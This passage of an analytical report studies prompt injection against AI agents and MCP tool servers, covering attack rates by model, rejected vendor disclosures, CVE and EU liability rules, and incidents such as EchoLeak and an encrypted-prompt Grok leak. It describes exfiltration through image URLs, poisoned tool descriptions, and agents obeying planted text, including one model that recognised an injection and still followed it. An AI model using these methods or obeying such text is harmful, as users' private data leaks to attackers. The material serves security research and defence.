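| The agent made a harmful tool call, but no request reached the attacker's web server | 1,371 | 64.9% |
| A request reached that server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
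| A request reached that server with the secret | 255 | 12.1% |

Only 742 of the 2,113 successes reached the attacker's web server, and the secret arrived in 255 of them. Those 255 are about 2.8% of all scored cells, far below the headline figure of 22.9%.

The 2.8% figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 cells, the agent called a tool on the malicious MCP server, which recorded the call but did not send a web request. In a real attack, the attacker would have received whatever the agent put into that call. But a call could count as a success if it contained the attacker's address, even without the secret. The 22.9% is best read as the rate at which agents acted on the planted instructions, and the 2.8% as the rate of fully proven leaks.

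The counts appear reliable. The researchers checked 1,259 records by hand, and a second run of the whole test produced an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first.

### Why the researchers credited the models

Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found none that checked tool descriptions for planted instructions. The test results fit this finding. Nine of the 12 configurations, including the direct connection, had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The models varied far more:

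| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Most of the resistance probably came from the models, since every framework ran the same scenarios and none inspected the descriptions. Newer models were not always safer. Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2, although Anthropic's three newest models in the test all failed less than 2% of the time. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed its instructions.

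Three frameworks fell outside the narrow range for reasons that had little to do with detecting attacks. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it does not allow two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios where the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because its software rarely completed the outgoing requests. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

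Averages also hide some effects of the framework. Across the nine similar configurations, the attack's success rate against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points. A developer who uses that model could be noticeably safer with one framework than another, even though none of the frameworks had an intentional defense against the attack.

The best model scores also call for some caution. The provider's content filter blocked some requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model could answer, and the researchers excluded those cases as errors. Even if all of the model's errors had been successful attacks, its attack success rate would have been 13.5%, still far below the rates of the worst models. The scenarios came from published research, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training. Newer versions have since replaced several of the models.

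Frameworks could do more with little effort. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that checks tool descriptions for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed instructions in other languages and attacks outside the description. Such a scanner would be a useful extra barrier, but passing it would not be a good reason for a developer to connect an unknown server.

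### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all of them:

| Recipient | Subject | Reply | Who should act, according to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, first report | Authenticity of data from MCP servers | The library should pass the information on unchanged | Someone other than the library's developers |
| LangChain, second report | Tool inputs that skip a format check | The software works as intended | Nobody named |
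| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's definition | The attacker must already control a server that AutoGen's documentation treats as trusted | Whoever chooses the server |
| MCP software development kit | Rug pulls | Protection comes from reviewing tool calls in the host | The host application and its user |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | This is "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability" | The user, who should vet outside servers |

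The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop. Microsoft and deepset disclaimed responsibility by pointing to the user's configuration, and LangChain's second answer was that the behavior was intended. Deepset also promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation, so its rejection was less complete than the others.

Shaikh and Montaruli interpret LangChain's position as leaving validation to model providers, but the quoted replies say only that the library is the wrong place for validation, without naming the right one.

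The reply about rug pulls makes a fair technical point, since a malicious server could choose not to send the notification of tool changes that the researchers had raised. But reviewing tool calls does not reveal that a description has changed, particularly if the resulting calls go to legitimate tools. Software could instead store a fingerprint of each approved description and alert the user when the description no longer matches. This check would not depend on the attacker's cooperation, and Shaikh and Montaruli recommend it, as does *MCP-38*.

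### Whether there is an "accountability vacuum"

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that their five rejections reveal a "structural accountability vacuum", in which no layer of the system takes responsibility. The replies show that four organizations declined to check tool descriptions or inputs in their own components, but four organizations are a small sample for a claim about a whole industry. Only LangChain and deepset replied about frameworks in the main test. Microsoft's reply concerned AutoGen, while the researchers had tested AG2, a separate project that began as a copy of AutoGen. The study records no reply from a company acting as a model provider or as the maker of a finished application such as Claude Desktop.

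The threat model matters even more than the sample size. In this study, the attacker runs a server that the victim has installed, which Microsoft can reasonably compare to installing any other malicious program. All the servers in the test ran on the same machine as the agent, where a program can often read the user's files itself without needing to mislead a model.

This defense is weaker for a remote server that cannot see the user's files, because a poisoned description could give its operator access they did not already have. Deepset compared MCP servers to any other outside service that developers should vet, but an ordinary weather service usually cannot make a program open private files through a different service. Users who trust a company to report the weather have not agreed to let it direct their other tools. *MCP-ITP* therefore treats servers as untrusted, even when they run alongside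 benign ones.

Vetting servers also doesn't help when a legitimate tool delivers a stranger's text, as GitHub's MCP server did in Invariant's demonstration. The five replies therefore provide little evidence of how the same organizations would respond to such a leak.

LangChain rejected both reports about tools, but it was among the four frameworks whose developers acknowledged the risk in the email study, where the attacker only had to send a message. These responses are not necessarily inconsistent, because the two studies reported different flaws. They suggest that a framework's developers may acknowledge a flaw when the attacker is an outsider but reject the report when the attacker controls a tool the user installed.

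### Replies to the HalluSquatting study

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues examined HalluSquatting, their name for an attack that exploits an agent's wrong guess at the address of something the user wants to download. They raised the same problem with platforms, model providers and application makers, which makes the study a better test of whether each party passes responsibility to another.

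On GitHub, a project's address includes its owner's name, which users often leave out. If a user asks for a popular new project by its title alone, the model may make up the owner's name. An attacker can find out which made-up names are most common, register them and put instructions for the agent in a copy of the project. The user then receives the attacker's copy instead of the legitimate project.

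Spira and colleagues tested several coding assistants, and the complete attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the product. They also tested OpenClaw and two related agents, which install add-ons called skills from the ClawHub marketplace. In 38 of 40 attempts to install one very popular skill, OpenClaw chose the same wrong name, which nobody had registered. The researchers published only harmless copies and added the malicious parts on their own machines, so they did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub would detect a malicious upload.

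The four companies most directly comparable with the earlier disputes replied as follows:

| Company | Date in 2026 | Reply | Change promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 4 March | Hallucination and prompt injection are risks of any use of language models | Would consider warnings or other safeguards |
| Cursor | 23 March | Ineligible for a bounty, because the program excludes asking the AI to run untrusted instructions | None |
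| OpenAI | 6 May | The content of prompts and answers is out of scope unless it has a further, verifiable effect on the security of a covered service | None |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | Out of scope, because a trusted operator installed the skill | None |

Cline gave the most constructive answer, two weeks after an attacker published a tampered version of its tool. It promised only to consider changes, but unlike the other three, it treated the problem as something its product might address.

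Cursor and OpenClaw both said the user had chosen untrusted material. That misses the study's main point, which is that the user asked for a legitimate project or skill and the agent selected the wrong one. Their argument is weaker than Microsoft's in its reply about AutoGen, where the user had at least connected the malicious server. OpenClaw also said that prompt injection would not qualify for a CVE unless the attack bypassed a separate protection, such as a sandbox or an approval step.

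OpenAI's reply, sent through Bugcrowd, was about the limits of its bounty program. Some of the tests used OpenAI's models, but in other companies' applications. The reply therefore does not show that OpenAI considered the behavior harmless or had ruled out training its models to avoid it. Cursor's reply was also a decision about payment, and the company had fixed other prompt injection flaws.

GitHub said that anyone may register an available name and that the risk came from models and agents. Anthropic said that the tested agents were other companies' products and that its program excluded hallucinations. It referred the researchers to a separate address for model behavior, but they had received no reply from that address when they published. Cursor and OpenClaw had pointed to what the user chose to trust, so all four companies placed responsibility elsewhere. These replies support the idea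 of a vacuum better than the study that introduced the phrase did, though only for this one flaw.

Even here, some companies accepted part of the work. Google passed the report to a product team to decide whether to fix the problem. ClawHub argued that its malware checks would stop many attacks but agreed that wrongly guessed names were a supply-chain risk. It was considering reserving the most dangerous names and requiring agents to look up a skill before installing it.

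The tests support that second idea. In one set of runs with Cursor's command-line tool, the agent searched for the project first 99% of the time and chose a wrong address in 12% of cases. In another set, it searched first 2% of the time and chose a wrong address in 98% of cases. The sets differed in other ways, so searching may not explain the whole gap, but an application's developers can make the agent search first without a new model.

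### Where the evidence agrees

Vendors distinguished a model's behavior from a security breach in similar ways in their policies and their replies. The policies covered unauthorized access to data but often excluded jailbreaking and hallucination. In their replies, OpenAI and OpenClaw asked for a further security effect or a separate bypass.

The attack studies show why this distinction is hard to apply. The email agents in Wu and colleagues' tests already had permission to read and send mail, so an attacker could obtain private messages without breaking any access control. A program that requires a separate bypass would exclude that leak, even though no policy in Piao and colleagues' sample ruled out this kind of data exposure.

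No model in Shaikh and Montaruli's test resisted every attack, but attacks succeeded more than a hundred times as often against the worst model as against the best. Model providers can evidently greatly reduce the risk, at least for known attacks, which also qualifies the claim that vendors cannot directly fix model flaws. Application developers can reduce the risk further by checking an email's claims or searching before a download.

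The vendors' response rates are much harder to compare. Twenty-two of 67 vendors acknowledged the email attack, while all five reports about MCP tools were rejected. The MCP attack required a malicious server, whereas the other required only an email, and vendors that acknowledged a flaw did not necessarily fix it. Only one of the three attack studies, by Wu and colleagues, reported whether vendors had fixed the flaws. The other two included no retests after the vendors replied, so it is unknown whether Cline added warnings or deepset clarified its documentation.

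## Disclosure rules and EU law on who must fix and warn

The vendors in these studies could largely set their own grounds for rejecting a report. The CVE Program's rules determine who may record a flaw in the public catalogue but do not require anyone to fix it. Two EU laws go further. The Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and the new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

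A hypothetical case helps compare these rules. A company sells a bookkeeping agent that consumers in the EU install on their own computers. The agent uses another firm's language model over the internet and reads email through an open-source MCP server, which unpaid volunteers maintain and the company ships with the agent. A stranger emails a customer an invoice containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them, collecting the customer's bank statements and putting the figures into the URL of an image on the stranger's server. When the agent's window loads the image, the figures are sent to the stranger.

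### Who may assign a CVE

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign a CVE. The CVE Program has authorized several hundred CNAs, each for a stated scope. Many are software makers that cover their own products. OpenAI is a CNA, and Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026 (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). Before that, another CNA had to assign any CVE for an Anthropic product, as VulnCheck did for the leak in Anthropic's Slack server.

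The current rules, in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August. The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign a number, and this is often the product's own maker. If it refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is public:

- **The flaw is public.** If the CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root must judge the flaw itself. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign a number.
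- **The flaw is private, and the CNA sees no vulnerability.** The person asking for a number must go through a dispute procedure.
- **The flaw is private, and the CNA accepts it but will not assign a number.** Another CNA with a suitable scope may do so.

A researcher whose report a vendor has rejected can therefore trigger a new decision by publishing it. This creates an awkward incentive to publish even when no fix exists.

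The rules also recommend that a CNA disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm or if people outside the company need to act on it or assess it. The rules' revision history lists no change to this recommendation since May 2024, so it already applied when makers of coding agents paid for reports without issuing CVEs. But a CNA may decline to follow a recommendation, and Anthropic was not yet a CNA.

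### Hosted services and default settings

A CNA may not decide whether to assign a CVE based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud software or AI. A CVE record that covers only hosted services must be tagged as such. Microsoft, for example, issued a CVE for the Copilot leak that Varonis found, a flaw Microsoft repaired on its own servers. CVE Program minutes (2024) record that Google had followed Microsoft in publishing CVEs that require no action by customers.

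OpenAI's CVE policy (OpenAI, 2025) is narrower. The company will generally not reserve CVE numbers for server-side issues and will not assign them for misconfigurations, and the policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behavior. Most of the ChatGPT leaks therefore have no CVE, although a flaw in the Mac app could qualify because OpenAI distributes that software.

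OpenAI has a practical reason for this policy, since customers cannot install a server-side fix. But customers may still need to replace a stolen key or check which conversations leaked. The policy also comes close to what the CVE rules forbid, though the word "generally" allows exceptions. Once such a flaw is public, the decision passes to a Root because OpenAI has refused in advance.

The August 2026 rules include more guidance on default settings. A CNA should treat a default as a vulnerability if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented, but should not treat a well-documented change by an authorized user as one. By this test, Claude's "Package managers only" setting, which allowed uploads to a stranger's account, looks like a vulnerability, while the broad token in GitLost looks more like a user's choice. Both classifications are interpretations. The new rules do not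 apply to earlier CVE decisions.

Vendors can also cite a rule that bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection method is usually not a vulnerability. The rule does not cover software that loads images from any server, because that weakness is a missing restriction.

### When every recipient declines

Suppose a researcher reports the bookkeeping leak to all three parties, and each replies that its own component worked as designed. Each CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign CVE IDs only to flaws within its own scope, and the CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product. A flaw in the combination of components fits this definition poorly unless someone sells the combination.

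Here the agent company does sell the agent. The rules also cover flaws that arise because one product uses another. If the other product can be used safely, each unsafe implementation gets its own CVE; otherwise, a single CVE covers the problem. The agent company could have prevented this leak, with the same model and server, by refusing to load pictures from unknown addresses, so the best reading is that the agent should get the CVE.

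If the researcher had instead found a flaw in the server's own code, the agent company would have to let the volunteers decide first whether to assign a CVE number, but only if the volunteers were a CNA. Projects like theirs often have no CNA, and in those cases MITRE typically assigns the number as the CNA of last resort.

A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should assign a CVE number. This weakens the architectural disclaimer, because a CNA that is unsure which component is at fault should still record the flaw. But a company that firmly denies any flaw in its product can still refuse, because it is not uncertain.

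### What the CVE Program has said about AI

In late 2024, a CVE Program board member warned that outside organizations might set the rules for AI vulnerabilities if the program did not. A working group was drafting a position in January 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), and by October it had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection. The program's October *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar position.

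This view fits the repairs to ChatGPT and Copilot Chat, since neither repair required a better model. It also suits companies that make models, because flaws would be publicly recorded against someone else. Customers would then have to rely on test results, not CVEs, to learn how widely models differ in their resistance to planted text.

Prompt injection leaks can receive ordinary CVEs. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to obtain a private issue. The entry gives the affected versions.

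Open-source tool servers have also gained a specialist CNA. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance announced that its CSAI Foundation could assign CVEs for AI infrastructure, including MCP servers (Dumbris, 2026, *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers*). The volunteers in the bookkeeping case might be able to use this CNA, but it would not settle whether their server was at fault.

The program's more recent work deals mainly with flaws that AI tools find in other software. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA described findings in dependencies and abandoned projects where nobody was clearly responsible for assigning a CVE. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets rules for AI companies that find such flaws. They must let the product's maker assign the CVE if it is a CNA. Otherwise,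 they may assign one themselves after 72 hours if no other CNA has.

### What a coordinator can do

FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, has published guidance for flaws that involve several vendors. The guidance aims to improve communication among everyone involved, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST releases updated coordination principles for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* defines a coordinator as an "optional participant" who can help vendors and finders handle and disclose a flaw. HackerOne's summary, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, says the guidance also calls for clear communication, a quick response if details come out early, and minimal exposure for the people at risk.

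In the bookkeeping case, a coordinator could bring all three parties into one discussion. The agent company would then learn that neither of the others planned a change, and all three could agree on a publication date. In the earlier disputes, by contrast, Bugcrowd and HackerOne screened reports for a single vendor.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, makes this role more formal by requiring each member state to name a security response team as coordinator. The team's tasks include contacting the companies concerned, helping the person who reports a flaw, negotiating disclosure dates and managing flaws that affect several organizations. They do not include ordering a company to repair its product.

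### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include installed software. As adopted, its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed, but the consolidated text it lists has the same date as the original publication.

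A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must notify the national coordinating team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products already on the market.

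A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's test on their own account does not meet this definition, so most of the leaks described so far would not have required a report. The Cline compromise might have, but it happened almost seven months before the reporting duty began.

The duties that start in December 2027 cover more of the dispute over who must fix a flaw and who must warn others. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use other parties' components in their products, according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Obligations of Economic Operators*. If they find a flaw in a component, they must tell whoever makes or maintains it and deal with the flaw in their own product. They must also have a policy for coordinated disclosure, according to a summary by DataGuidance.

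Once a security update is available, a manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected products and the remedy. It may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to update. This duty would make it much harder for a company to fix a coding agent without publishing an advisory, provided the company or an authority classed the behavior as a vulnerability. Products already on the market in December 2027 are mostly exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer later makes substantial modifications to the product.

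The Act covers only some hosted services. It applies to a manufacturer's remote processing if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act therefore usually covers the maker's own servers when they support a desktop assistant, but it generally doesn't cover the same assistant offered only through a browser.

### The Product Liability Directive

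The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation instead of repairs. It replaces a 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under that earlier law. The new directive expressly includes software, and its preamble extends this to AI systems and software supplied as an online service.

An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so a manufacturer cannot defend its component just by describing how it works on its own.

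If a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product or approves the component, the component's maker can be liable alongside the manufacturer. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others. An attacker's involvement does not reduce what the companies owe the victim.

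However, the directive compensates individuals only for death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, a privacy infringement alone does not create liability. The most typical result of prompt injection is that data, such as someone's bank statements, is copied, which falls outside the directive because the originals remain intact. A customer would usually have to claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which allows compensation for both financial and non-material harm.

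Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, individuals generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, so a customer's rights will depend on whether the relevant country has passed its legislation. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but cannot rewrite that law.

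### The bookkeeping leak under both laws

The table covers cases in which a criminal carried out the attack and the agent went on sale after 9 December 2026 in a country that had adopted the directive.

| Question | Answer | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agent company report the attack? | Yes, once it has reliable evidence that the criminal exploited a vulnerability in the agent | The duty is settled; treating obedience to planted text as a vulnerability is an interpretation, though the Act's definition is broad |
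| Must it tell the volunteers about a flaw in their server? | Yes, once the December 2027 duties apply to the agent | The duty is settled; whether a server that worked as designed has a flaw is open |
| Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover the model firm? | Probably not, if the firm only offers the model online | Interpretation |
| Do the volunteers owe compensation under the directive? | No, if they supply the server outside any commercial activity | Settled |
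| Can the customer claim under the directive for the leak alone? | No | Settled by the directive's list of damage and its preamble |
| Can the customer claim if the agent also deletes family photos? | Probably, against the agent company and perhaps the model firm | Interpretation |

The volunteers' exemption does not protect the agent company, because a business that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect that the software causes. If the customer had installed the server instead, the company could argue that it never approved the connection. A court would have to decide whether listing a server in a connector directory, or merely supporting MCP, amounts to approval.

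The photo claim would also depend on whether being susceptible to planted text makes the agent defective. The company could argue that no known model resists every attack, so customers cannot expect perfect resistance. A customer could reply that the agent did not need to load pictures from strangers' servers or delete files without asking, and that other products already blocked such actions. The customer's argument is stronger because it concerns safeguards the company could have added.

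Manufacturers also have a defense if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect, though member states may limit this defense. It looks weak for indirect prompt injection, which researchers had described by 2023. The defense depends on whether anyone could have discovered the problem, even if nobody can fully fix it.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) considered a related problem in financial services, data protection and other regulated fields. They argue that no single company in an AI supply chain sees the whole system, and that some risks appear only when its parts interact. They would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also assign duties to its suppliers according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which supplies both models and applications,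 funded the research.

These criteria suit the bookkeeping case, where the agent company could have prevented the leak despite its incomplete knowledge of the model.

Courts and regulators will have to decide how much weight such arguments deserve. The disputes described so far were between researchers and vendors, and the published accounts of them include no ruling on who was responsible for a leak. An authority may still have considered the question, because settlements and regulatory inquiries can remain confidential.

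## Did anyone vouch for the whole system?

The published record of these disputes contains many claims about individual components but no claim about a whole system that is backed by evidence. OpenAI explained which web addresses ChatGPT would open, and GitHub explained what its agent could do within its permissions. Neither company argued that an outsider could not get private data out of the combined system. Aviation engineers had a similar problem about 25 years ago, when aircraft functions that had run on separate computers began to share one, and their methods show what an argument about the whole system would need.

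### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) divides it into objectives, argument, evidence and context, the conditions under which the argument applies. A traditional safety case covers one fixed design, so changing one part can mean reviewing the whole case. Kelly proposed building safety cases from modules that follow the structure of the system.

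Each module has an interface that lists the claims the module supports and the claims it relies on other modules to support. To combine two modules, an engineer matches the claims one relies on with the claims the other supports, then checks that their evidence and context agree. If one argument assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and another assumes 20–30°C, both may be sound, but they cannot support a joint claim. Kelly cites the Ariane V rocket as an example of the severe effects of undeclared assumptions.

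Even if every module is sound, the system's parts can affect each other in ways that no single module covers. Kelly wants separate modules for these interactions. Bate and Kelly (2003) add that engineers must design the system itself to have properties such as independence between its parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes similar networks of reusable modules for AI systems. Continual evaluation may be the only way for developers to show that these systems are safe.

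### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The logic behind these interfaces is called assume-guarantee reasoning. For each component *i*, let A*ᵢ* be what the component needs from its surroundings and G*ᵢ* what it then delivers. An end-to-end claim C requires someone to show that:

1. each component delivers G*ᵢ* whenever A*ᵢ* is true
2. every A*ᵢ* is in fact true, because of the setting or the guarantees of other components
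3. all the guarantees together imply C

A supplier can test its own component without knowing the rest of the system, but checking the assumptions and the final claim requires knowing the combined system.

In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) warns that this reasoning can become circular. An assistant's maker might rely on a connector to return only harmless text, while the connector's maker relies on the assistant to ignore harmful text. Both guarantees can then fail together, even though each would hold if the other did.

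Certification also has to cover what happens when a part fails. Rushby's example is Concorde's tires. In normal operation, they touched the runway and gave off heat after takeoff. But a disintegrating tire could pierce a fuel tank, a path missing from any description of the normal interfaces. A misled model creates a similar path between a public issue and a private file.

Rushby's answer is partitioning, which uses mechanisms outside a component to stop its failure from spreading, because a failed component may not stay within its limits. Rushby also advises against letting one component control what another does next. AI agents allow this by design, because text returned by one tool can determine which tool the agent uses next.

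### The GitHub leak, taken apart

The claim to test is that a stranger who can post a public issue cannot obtain private code. In Invariant's 2025 demonstration, a planted issue led Claude to copy private data into a public pull request through GitHub's MCP server. The table lists each part's guarantee and assumption, as inferred from how the products behaved rather than stated by Anthropic or GitHub.

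| Part | Guarantee | Assumption | Had anyone shown the assumption to be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Claude 4 Opus) | It usually ignores planted instructions | Other parts limit the damage when it follows them | No |
| Client (Claude Desktop) | It asks before each tool call, unless the user has chosen "Always Allow" | The user reads each request and understands its consequences | No |
| Tool server (GitHub's MCP server) | It does only what the token permits | Each request reflects the token owner's wishes | No |
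| Token owner | The token is valid and covers the user's work | The agent will not move private text to a public place | No |

The leak can happen even if all four guarantees hold. A model that usually resists can fail once, and the server then carries out a permitted request that its user never wanted. The assumptions are also circular. The server depends on the model and client to send only wanted requests, the client depends on the user to catch bad ones, and the user depends on the model not to make them.

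The MCP specification did not guarantee that the whole system was safe. The 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required client applications to get the user's consent before running any tool and said users should understand what each tool does, but it acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce these principles. A new version took effect on 28 July 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, it moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. That makes it clearer who should check an assumption, but they still have to check it.

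Better model training would not have been enough to show that the whole system was safe either. Invariant Labs pointed out that a model's developer cannot anticipate every organization's security needs, and reported that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors missed this attack.

### Two ways to make the claim true

The token owner could have made a narrower version of the claim true by using a token limited to the public repository, because no request through the server could then return private code. This assumes that the agent has no other route to the code, such as a copy on the user's computer or a second connector. It is much easier for the owner to check this than to predict how a model will react to a stranger's text.

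The other option is to block the ways data can leave. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) began letting customers choose exactly which of the server's tools an agent could use. An agent with only the tools for reading issues and files cannot open a pull request. GitHub presented the feature mainly as a way to customize the server and save space in the model's context. It also supports a strong security argument, though someone would still have to show that the client could not send data out through a link, an image or another connector.

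GitHub's own protections support weaker arguments. The scan for secrets does not cover ordinary source code, and lockdown mode works only if the software correctly identifies who has push access. The security company Aikido reported that versions before 1.0.3 could get this wrong and let an attacker bypass the filter. This flaw is separate from the mix-up of users' credentials that became public in June 2026. A guarantee in a safety case therefore needs evidence about the software as built, as well as a description of what it should do.

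### What a small failure rate does and does not imply

A model provider might offer a low failure rate in place of a firm guarantee. Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability 1.5%, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. The probability that all 200 attempts fail is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. The probability of at least one success is therefore

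1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The 1.5% is an invented input, so this calculation does not measure any product. Even a measured average over many scenarios would not be the chance that a particular attack will work against a particular customer.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If 1.5% of planted texts always work and the rest never do, repeating one randomly chosen text 200 times still gives a 1.5% chance of success. A defender might also notice the early attempts and block the sender. But an attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula predicts.

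Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured how much an attacker gains by refining failed attempts. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write emails meant to make an email assistant send a message its user had not authorized. Across 150 scenarios, the unrefined emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. The attacking model then got up to 45 tries per scenario, with feedback after each failure, and succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. If the 45 tries had been independent, each with the original success rate, the attack would have succeeded in only about 26% of scenarios.

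Much of the gap came from better emails, since the attacking model's first try already worked 61.4% of the time. That model had the assistant's standing instructions, along with advice on which kinds of false claims would be convincing. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. A second model used as a safeguard might therefore fail on the same text as the first, so multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk.

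The test was harsh because the assistant's instructions told it to act without asking the user when it judged an action appropriate. The test also counted unauthorized emails, not stolen data, so 96.7% is not a leak rate.

### Products with a single owner

Three cases cast doubt on the idea that divided ownership is the main cause of these leaks. In each, one company controlled nearly every part of the system and still did not prevent the leak.

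In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot found by the security company Aim Labs. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot put internal company data into the web address of an image. The data could then leave through a Microsoft Teams address that Copilot's page trusted, without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft ran the assistant, the mailbox and the trusted address, but they were unsafe in combination. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

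Varonis gave the name CoSnitch to CVE-2026-24301, a chain of three weaknesses in Copilot. According to TechRadar, the researchers found it by asking Copilot why it refused their requests and using the explanations to map its defenses. When a victim clicked a link to Copilot's real website, a request contained in the link ran immediately. The attack could send out information from the victim's Copilot sessions and from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive. A web page could also plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory, which remained even after a password change.

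Varonis informed Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no evidence that criminals had used it. Microsoft didn't own the connected Google services, but it could repair Copilot without Google's help. Varonis therefore had one company to contact, and the flaw received one CVE, but the repair still took about eight months.

Grok, the assistant made by xAI, is the clearest case. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack that starts when a user asks Grok to summarize a web page:

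1. The page contains encrypted instructions and the key needed to decrypt them. Filters that scan text see only scrambled characters.
2. Grok runs a program in its own sandbox to decrypt the instructions.
3. The model treats the result as more trustworthy than the web page it came from, and follows it.
4. Grok sends the user's chat data to the attacker's web address.

The filter's guarantee that it catches harmful text it can read might have been true. But this protected the system only if no later step turned unreadable text into instructions, and xAI's own sandbox did so. Adversa AI recommends tracking where text came from, even after decryption, and restricting tool calls built from it, which would not require any other company's cooperation.

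Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The next day, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) relayed an Ars Technica report that Grok was still leaking data. Grok had a single owner, yet the leak was still open about two months after Adversa AI reported it. These August reports do not establish whether the attack still works in December.

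### The integrator as owner of the claim

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how many parties could be at fault when an agent causes harm. Twenty researchers tested agents over two weeks, and one agent disabled its owner's email at someone else's request. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the person who asked, the agent, its owner, the framework's developers or the model provider, and leave the question open. Vouching for the whole system requires someone to take responsibility for that claim before anything goes wrong, which narrows the choice.

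The integrator, which selects and connects the parts, is the natural party to vouch for the whole system. Only the integrator knows the whole combination, so only it can check every assumption. Aviation authorities likewise approve the whole airplane, even though many suppliers make its components. The Cyber Resilience Act also imposes a duty of care over other parties' components.

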